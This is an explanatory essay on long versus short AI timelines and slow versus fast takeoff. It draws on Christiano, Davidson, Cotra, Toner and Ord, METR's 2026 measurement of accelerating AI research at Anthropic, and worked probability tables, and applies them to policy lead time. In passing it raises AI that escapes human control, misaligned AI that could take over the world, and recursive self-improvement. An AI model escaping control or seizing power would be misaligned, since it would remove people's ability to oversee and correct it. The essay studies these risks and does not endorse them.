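# Long AI timelines and slow takeoff: what each implies for when policy can be influenced

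## What do "long timelines" and "slow takeoff" mean?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, usually human-level AI, which can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People with long timelines expect human-level AI to be more than about ten years away. Takeoff is the rise from AI that has society-wide effects to AI far beyond human ability. A slow takeoff would last years or decades, and a fast one would last months or less.

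A timeline is a date for an event, while takeoff speed is how steeply AI's abilities and effects build up around that date. A government that knew human-level AI would arrive in 2045 still wouldn't know whether 2040 would look much like today or whether AI would have upended half the labour market by then. This matters for policy because laws and agencies have to be ready for the first large shock, meaning the first AI-driven change big enough to disrupt an economy, a security system or a government's agenda. The years between that shock and human-level AI are the lead-up, and the arrival date alone doesn't determine how many there will be.

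### How "long" came to mean ten or twenty years

Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, traced the change in her essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. In 2016, she recalls, it took an 8,500-word blog post to defend the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. "Short" timelines then meant perhaps 10 or 20 years. People who held them argued that work should start right away on safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at AI companies, because these could take years or decades to put in place. Their opponents, with "long" timelines, saw no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive within, say, 30 years, and wanted attention to go to bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions.

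Since ChatGPT's release, the term "long timelines" has come to mean shorter periods. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord draws on Toner's essay and notes that defenders of long timelines now talk about 10 or 20 years. His example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

So a twenty-year estimate, which would have sounded alarmist in 2016, now sounds sceptical. "Long timelines" therefore no longer implies that preparation can wait, since earlier advocates of short timelines used that same estimate to argue for starting at once. (In papers from before 2022, "long" means thirty years or more.) One reader who commented on Toner's essay thought the shift had happened mostly in tech circles, citing a room of computational physicists who, two months earlier, had laughed when asked whether AI could soon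 do their jobs. That's only an anecdote, but the older meaning may well survive among lawmakers too.

Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites these figures.

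### Measuring a takeoff

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave takeoff its classic meaning, the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff in his scheme takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, he models the speed as a ratio:

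Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows with the AI's own ability, and if recalcitrance doesn't grow to match, the AI's intelligence rises explosively.

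Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. This makes his measure awkward for policy, because it leaves out everything AI does to the world before then.

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines slow takeoff in terms of world output, which statisticians already try to measure, instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end first because an economy that doubles in one year also at least doubles over the four years around it, assuming it never shrinks. Without that requirement, every takeoff would count as slow.

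The test can also be stated in growth rates. Doubling over *n* years takes annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which is about 19% for four years and 100% for one year. An economy growing at 3% a year needs about 23 years to double. In Christiano's "slow" world, output therefore grows roughly six times as fast as the 3% economy for four years, and then speeds up again.

Exceptions to this pattern are rare in history. For the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo checked estimates of gross world product for any doubling in *n* years that did not follow a doubling in 4*n* years. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly because the records are thin, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. Even a change as dramatic as the Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this test. A takeoff that failed the test would have no precedent in the last five thousand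 years of these estimates, though that doesn't rule it out.

However, Tom Davidson points out in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that AI's abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere keep the effect on GDP small or late. He therefore measures takeoff by ability, as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows and could make them within a year if they gave it priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI that would replace the people now doing the work.

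Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. World GDP is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so 20% of labour's share is about $10 trillion a year. In practice, the share of tasks that AI could perform is hard to observe, and new tasks keep appearing in the economy.

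Two people who expect the same future can disagree about whether takeoff will be slow because they measure it differently. Davidson's best guess is about three years from 20% to 100%, and then less than a year to superintelligence. By Bostrom's measure, that is a moderate takeoff, which could be over in months. Measured from the first society-wide effects, it lasts for years.

### Slow and smooth are different things

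People often confuse "slow" with "continuous", which means free of sudden jumps. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA defines speed as how quickly capabilities improve and continuity as whether they improve smoothly, so continuous progress can still be very fast.

The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a toy economy. AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Hold human output at 1 and start when AI output is 1/81. Total output then runs 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2, 4, which means annual growth of about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the first four of those years contain a full doubling, so this economy passes Christiano's test. Output never jumps suddenly, but a finance minister would see growth go from unremarkable to the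 fastest in recorded history in about three years.

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He gives about a 15% chance that takeoff takes less than a year, even if progress is continuous. This could happen because AI that can do every task might not be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of them, and the less capable AI would already be helping to improve AI.

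The Decoder reports that OpenAI no longer expects AGI to come as a dramatic breakthrough and now sees a continuous process. That change concerns how smooth progress will be and leaves open how fast it will be. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had already said that even a transition that starts slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages.

### Capability and diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through firms, governments and daily life. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged behind adoption by two to four decades. A researcher who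 predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which is good evidence of fast access to AI but rather weak evidence of fast transformation. The figure is the usual counter-example to the idea that AI will diffuse as slowly as electricity did, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". He guesses that, if people keep AI under control, it would take about ten years for AI use to rise from 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, compared with three years for capabilities takeoff. The difference comes from ordinary delays in deployment, resistance from workers and organisations facing replacement, and caution. He isn't confident in this. AI companies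 might keep their systems for internal research and then suddenly release far stronger ones, and AI that escaped human control wouldn't depend on anyone deploying it.

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that much of today's disagreement about AI risk is about this. She suspects, though she has no survey to support it, that many people who don't worry about extreme risks now expect AGI very soon but a transformed world only much later. She prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, her measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year then brought. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months, and then centuries' worth of technology arrive within months,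 weeks or even days. On what she calls the "slow" view, machines must first automate the physical side of AI production too, including chipmaking, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. The sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, if at all, and think there will be no takeoff.

Cotra notes that people with the very shortest timelines often have a milder version of AGI in mind, which makes them seem to expect a slower takeoff than they do. It helps to know what someone means by AGI before classifying their view as "short timelines, slow takeoff".

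The stage that matters depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to what AI systems can do, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it, whereas labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the economy.

### The four combinations

Either kind of timeline can go with either speed of takeoff.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
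|---|---|---|
| **Long timelines** | Human-level AI is more than ten years off, but weaker AI may reshape society for years before it arrives. | AI stays a fairly ordinary technology for a decade or more, and then everything happens within months. |
| **Short timelines** | Society-wide effects begin soon, or have begun, and go on building for years. | Human-level AI arrives within ten years or so, with little visible build-up. |

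The cells aren't equally likely, because date and speed share causes. In Davidson's model, short timelines are linked to fast takeoff. If human-level AI is easy to build, the gap between partial and full automation is smaller, and developers can cross it quickly by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Sam Altman, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, links short timelines to slow takeoff instead. His reason is compute overhang, which is computing power that is available but not yet used for AI. A longer wait might produce a larger overhang, and progress can jump when somebody uses it. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns how hard the problem is and the other how much idle hardware accumulates in the meantime.

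Altman wrote that many at OpenAI considered short timelines with slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. That ranking depends entirely on his claims that waiting makes takeoff faster and coordination harder. Without those claims, long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would seem safer, because they would allow more time beforehand.

### What influencing policy involves

Policy passes through several stages, and people outside government can affect each of them. Setting the agenda means getting officials to treat a problem as one that needs a decision now. Ministers and legislators can take up only a few new problems at a time, and AI competes with wars, budgets and recent events. Drafting a rule then means deciding what systems it covers, how to test them and which agency gets the power to act. Adoption needs a majority, often in more than one chamber or among many member states,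 and an election can undo a year of bargaining. Enforcement needs money, technical guidance and staff who understand the systems, and companies may challenge the rule in court.

AI keeps changing while a law is being written. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved its version in June 2023, with another round of negotiation still to come. ChatGPT came out between those dates, and lawmakers added a category for the large general-purpose models behind products like it.

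A preparation's lead time is the time between starting it and having it ready. One advantage of a gradual transition, according to OpenAI's essay, is that it gives policymakers time to understand what is happening and put regulation in place. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought was available. If a law takes four years from agenda to enforcement and nobody starts work on it before the first large shock, it can still come into force before human-level AI when the lead-up lasts a decade. If the lead-up lasts only a few months, the drafters will barely have agreed on definitions by the time human-level AI arrives.

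## How likely are long timelines and slow takeoff, separately and together?

For most of 2026, well-informed forecasters put the probability of long timelines between about 25% and slightly over 50%. In November, a study from inside one AI company convinced some of them that AI could take over AI research entirely by the end of 2027, which would make both long timelines and a slow takeoff much less likely. But the study has real weaknesses. The probability of long timelines and a slow takeoff together also depends on how strongly the two are correlated, which the study didn't measure.

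### Forecasts before and after November 2026

In an essay for Forethought earlier in 2026, Toby Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its makers never intended. This milestone is not quite the same as human-level AI. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance on either side. Since his median is twelve years away, he puts more than half of his probability on a wait of over ten years.

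Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines, had a distribution with the same lopsided shape. Ord reproduces his distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the probabilities by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The third of those terms ends in January 2037, so even Kokotajlo gave about a one in four chance of a wait of more than ten years.

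Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be roughly this wide. Smart people from different fields disagree about the date, and anyone who picks a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Each of the leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023 already has an 80% range covering at least 50 years. Forecasts can also change quickly. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Forecasters who revise their estimate that much probably shouldn't have been very confident in the old one, which is some reason for caution about the new one.

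All of these forecasts predate 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo. Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team in the world without AI. All of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo expected it sooner than the others did, and he gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

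They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution put the chance of a similar milestone by 2028 at only 27%.

The group had been revising its forecasts all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. He moved it partly because the length of coding task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling faster than he had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

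| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026, before METR's report | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% range 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reproduces it | 2026, before METR's report | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range 2027 to after 2050 |
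| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | AI that a company would keep in preference to its human software engineers | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's own) |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026, after METR's report | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November forecast is the only one in the table that uses the newest evidence, but it comes from one small group, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on it. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought errors very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Ord's argument from disagreement still applies, so a cautious reader could treat the new forecast as one more expert view. As an illustration, a reader who gave equal weight to Ord's distribution and to a post-November one with a 10% chance of a wait over ten years would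 put the chance of long timelines at roughly 30%.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of any speed-up came from Anthropic's own use of AI. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes the findings at length, lists these sources. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

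The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR's overall judgement, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the current pace on well-specified tasks is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but its researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

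*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The last figure matters for timelines because a forecast of human-level AI is about the whole field, and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually fast that year. METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the difference.

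The cause of the speed-up is harder to identify. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes likely played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues convert the 80% into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which is about what you get by crediting AI with 80% of one doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

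One alternative explanation is a one-off improvement in method. In April, before METR's study began, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight-line and accelerating trends predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the paper attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress without any AI doing research, and the speedup needn't happen again.

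Anthropic's staff report far larger effects. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They took little effort to give, and one person's speed-up isn't the company's. A standard formula shows how wide the gap between the two can be. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

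Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 12, the answer is about 1.85. So staff could be twelve times as fast at half of the work, and the company would still less than double its pace. (The 0.5 is an illustration; METR didn't estimate it.)

Anthropic's published figures had been lower than METR's. Its public risk report in August described AI's boost to research as significant but short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version gave a central estimate slightly under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in that private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In September, Anthropic's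 technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. When an estimate is this rough, crossing 2 is not a good reason to change timelines. It does matter for Anthropic's own safety rules, which tie precautions to signs of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

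Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

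Public models alone make a weaker case, because someone could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the trend didn't otherwise change. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

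A doubled pace doesn't by itself rule out long timelines. If human-level AI would take another 12 years at the old pace, it would take 6 years if the pace doubled and stayed there, or about 8.5 years if the field as a whole moved only 1.4 times as fast. Someone who expected it to take 25 years at the old pace would still have a long timeline of 12.5 years after the doubling. Cutting that to a year or two would require further acceleration.

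### Does the acceleration feed itself?

Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Meanwhile the easy improvements run out and each new one takes more work. Economists have a family of equations for this sort of contest, called semi-endogenous growth models. For AI software, a simple version is:

Growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the quality of the software and *R* is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *R* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes *A*^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows toward zero if λ is smaller. People call this acceleration a software-only singularity when it can continue without more chips.

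A small difference in returns greatly changes how long a takeoff lasts. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If each takes 20% more, they take about 26 years. With measurements as noisy as METR's, it would be hard to distinguish the two cases after one or two doublings.

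METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they got more detailed information, and they aren't confident in their current view. They were also told that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. The equation in which AI does all the research therefore describes a point Anthropic may be heading towards but hasn't reached.

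### Davidson's model and its successors

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson tried to put the whole loop, including chips, into one calculation. His model starts with a guess at how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms lower that requirement each year, while better chips and bigger budgets raise the amount of computation developers can afford. Human-level AI becomes possible when that amount reaches the requirement.

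An earlier model had also worked this way, with a steady trend for each factor. In Davidson's version, the trends respond to events, so investment rises as human-level AI gets closer, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. To model the second effect, he needed to estimate the gap between partial and full automation. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them.

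The length of the takeoff then depends on how quickly developers cover that gap. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than 5 times a year during takeoff, and could grow 100 times. A ten-thousandfold increase takes about 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. In his simulations, AI's help with research made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

In 2023 nobody could observe AI speeding up AI research by much, so Davidson had to guess how much it would. He expected that by the time AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be doing 20–40% of the tasks in AI research and speeding that research up by 1.3 to 1.8 times. The figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues draw from METR's report is near the top of that range. If the two numbers measure the same thing, takeoff as Davidson defined it may already have started in AI research,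 regardless of what is happening in the rest of the economy.

Newer models start from measurements. The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a software engineer, so in August Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes programmers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling, then 3, then 5, until it reaches the level at which the company no longer needs human programmers.

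After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, puts the Superhuman AI Researcher at July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. A newer toy model by Davidson gives about a year to superintelligence if a software-only singularity happens. Lifland and colleagues also ran their own full model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median for those runs was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a speed-up of just 1.2 times in May 2026.

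The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own data. The last method also raises a doubt because, before the report, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. The model may have been sound and the outcome simply unlikely, or the model may have been wrong, in which case its most extreme runs aren't an especially good guide to what comes next. The forecasters investigated why it had failed but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

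### How much could the physical world slow things down?

The best argument for a slower takeoff is that AI research needs more than thinking. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the chip supply chain is too complicated to expand quickly, even with more money. Davidson adds that new people take years to become useful at the cutting edge, particularly in hardware, and that some work can't be done in parallel.

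If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. If a tenth of AI research consisted of waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, research could go at most ten times as fast as before, which would still allow a decade of progress in a year. Bottlenecks in AI research can produce a slow takeoff only if they cover a large share of the work or get worse as the AI improves.

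Outside computing, waiting for results takes up a larger share of research time. A drug trial has to follow patients for months or years, and a battery has to go through its charging cycles before anyone knows how long it will last. So a very fast takeoff in software could happen alongside a much slower one in physical technology, which is the one Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure. No one knows how slow it would be, because AI with superhuman scientific ability might need far fewer experiments than people do.

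Paul Christiano's recent views show how much the choice of measure matters. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which *AI #196* recommends, he said that very rapid progress was on the way and that AI could take over within six to twelve months. He wants developers to pause until security and alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims people intend, are in much better shape. If AI goes far beyond human ability in 2027 and the economy follows at once, world output won't have time for the four-year doubling that his 2018 test requires for a slow takeoff, so takeoff counts as fast. If factories and power plants hold the economy back, output could still take four years to double first, and takeoff would count as slow even though AI had gone far beyond human ability at the start.

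### Do long timelines make slow takeoff likelier?

One reason to expect long timelines is that human-level AI is hard to build, and that difficulty would also tend to slow takeoff. AI has big advantages over people at some tasks, such as those with plenty of training data or easily checked answers, so it may automate a fifth of cognitive work long before it can do the rest. Davidson similarly suggests in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed in 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that get us nowhere near automating all of them.

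If AI arrives late, developers will also have used up some quick gains by then. Much recent progress has come from devoting a larger share of the world's chips to AI, and that share can't go above 100%. Chips may also be getting close to the limits of current technology.

Davidson's numbers show how strong this connection is in his model. His central estimate was that training human-level AI would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He then asked how his takeoff speeds would change if it took only about 10^31, a 100,000-fold reduction that implies a much earlier arrival.

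| Takeoff lasts less than | Harder to build (10^36) | Easier to build (10^31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Davidson's estimate of the chance of a takeoff longer than three years falls from 50% to 30% if human-level AI is easier to build. He also found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from his model unless training human-level AI required at least 10^38 FLOP. These are guesses from 2023, and he described his probabilities as not robust. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, because a harder problem should take longer at every stage.

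The order in which AI automates different kinds of research also suggests that long timelines and slow takeoff go together. A new algorithm can go from idea to test in days or weeks, while a new chip takes years and a new factory takes even longer. Davidson expects AI to automate its own research before it automates the wider economy, so the fastest feedback loop would start first. If that loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress, human-level AI comes soon and takeoff is fast. If human-level AI still hasn't arrived in the late 2030s, the loop probably stalled, leaving slower progress through chips, factories and robots.

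Sam Altman argues the opposite in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, because he thinks waiting lets a compute overhang build up. Davidson cites an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so a ten-year overhang would be four doublings, or 16 times as much computing for the same money. A ten-thousandfold gap is about 13.3 doublings, so a company that saved up ten years of hardware gains and used them all in one training run would cover about 30% of the gap in a single jump.

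If companies buy and use better chips as they appear, no hardware overhang forms, however long human-level AI takes. An overhang forms when something holds training back while chips keep improving, such as a moratorium on large training runs that later ends, or when a developer suddenly gets much more money. So the overhang argument applies to delays that people impose, and is much weaker when the delay comes from the difficulty of the problem.

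Altman also thought that coordination would be easier with short timelines. When he wrote in 2023, a handful of Western companies led the field, and most of them took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Over time, more companies catch up, commercial pressure grows, and any agreement has to include rival countries. A group of developers that could have agreed to go slowly through takeoff might no longer exist in fifteen years. A partial test came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. But a slowdown is harder to carry out than to support, and METR's measurements at Anthropic, which run to October, show the company still speeding up.

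Critics of Altman's position reply that companies can't choose a slow takeoff. If the technology allows AI to improve itself very quickly, building it sooner won't slow that process and will leave less time to prepare. Companies have some influence, since they can use up a hardware overhang before it gets large or agree to hold back near the end. How much influence they have depends on whether idle hardware or the difficulty of the remaining research affects takeoff speed more.

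The November evidence makes the cause of any delay more important. If human-level AI doesn't arrive within ten years, either something must have stopped the acceleration that METR measured or that acceleration was smaller than it looked. A bottleneck in data or experiments would make slow takeoff more likely, and so would a missing ability that takes years to add. The effect of a deliberate pause is harder to predict. It could slow takeoff if governments controlled how development restarted, or speed it up if chips accumulated in the meantime and everyone restarted at once.

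### A worked example

To illustrate the effect on the joint probability, suppose that long timelines have a probability of 0.4, and that slow takeoff has a probability of 0.7 if timelines are long and 0.3 if they are short. These numbers aren't anybody's forecast. For simplicity, every takeoff counts as either slow or fast.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long timelines** | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.40 |
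| **Short timelines** | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The estimated probability of long timelines and slow takeoff together is 0.28. Multiplying their separate probabilities, 0.40 and 0.46, gives about 0.18, which is more than a third too low because it assumes that date and speed are independent.

Long timelines could instead make slow takeoff less likely, as Altman's argument suggests. If the chance of long timelines is still 0.4, but the chance of slow takeoff is 0.4 under long timelines and 0.5 under short ones, then the overall chance of slow takeoff is still 0.46, but the chance of both falls to 0.16. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of each and still differ by almost a factor of two on the chance of both.

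Because the two are connected, evidence about takeoff speed is also evidence about timelines. In the original example, learning that takeoff would be slow should raise the probability of long timelines from 0.40 to 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61. Learning that it would be fast should lower the probability to 0.12/0.54, or about 0.22. METR's report is much weaker evidence of fast takeoff, so it should lower the probability by much less.

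The chance of getting both long timelines and slow takeoff also depends on the 0.4 for long timelines. With the same 0.7 for slow takeoff, replacing 0.4 with Kokotajlo's earlier 0.24 for a wait of more than ten years gives a joint probability of about 0.17. Using 0.55, roughly where Ord's median would put it, gives about 0.39. Using 0.1 gives 0.07, and most of the chance of a slow takeoff then falls under short timelines. The chance of slow takeoff with short timelines is probably set too high if human-level AI is due in 2027, because a lead-up of several years can't fit into one year unless the first large shock has already happened.

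## When would the first large shocks come under each combination?

If human-level AI arrives in 2045, the first large shock could come in 2044 or as early as 2030, depending on how long the lead-up is. A long timeline can therefore bring a first shock about as soon as a short one. But that requires a lead-up of about fifteen years, which is unlikely in Tom Davidson's model unless fairly small changes count as shocks.

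### Sooner than what?

Christiano made the best-known version of the argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), where he wrote that slow takeoff "seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". His companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), gives the reasoning. A crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds AGI, and that AI would have almost as big an impact. Weaker systems will therefore have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives. Christiano thinks this pattern has a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

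He wanted to settle what kind of world AGI would arrive in. He pictured people making decisions about AGI while everything around them was already going crazy. He thought his opponents pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of fast takeoff, called it disingenuous to say that slow takeoff brings AI's large impacts "sooner" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those impacts to come later, counting from today. If you draw both views on one graph, he says, the slow line starts rising a bit before the fast line peaks, then climbs gradually and peaks later. The slow view puts AI's impact early only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and people who disagree about how AI progress works will also disagree about that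 date.

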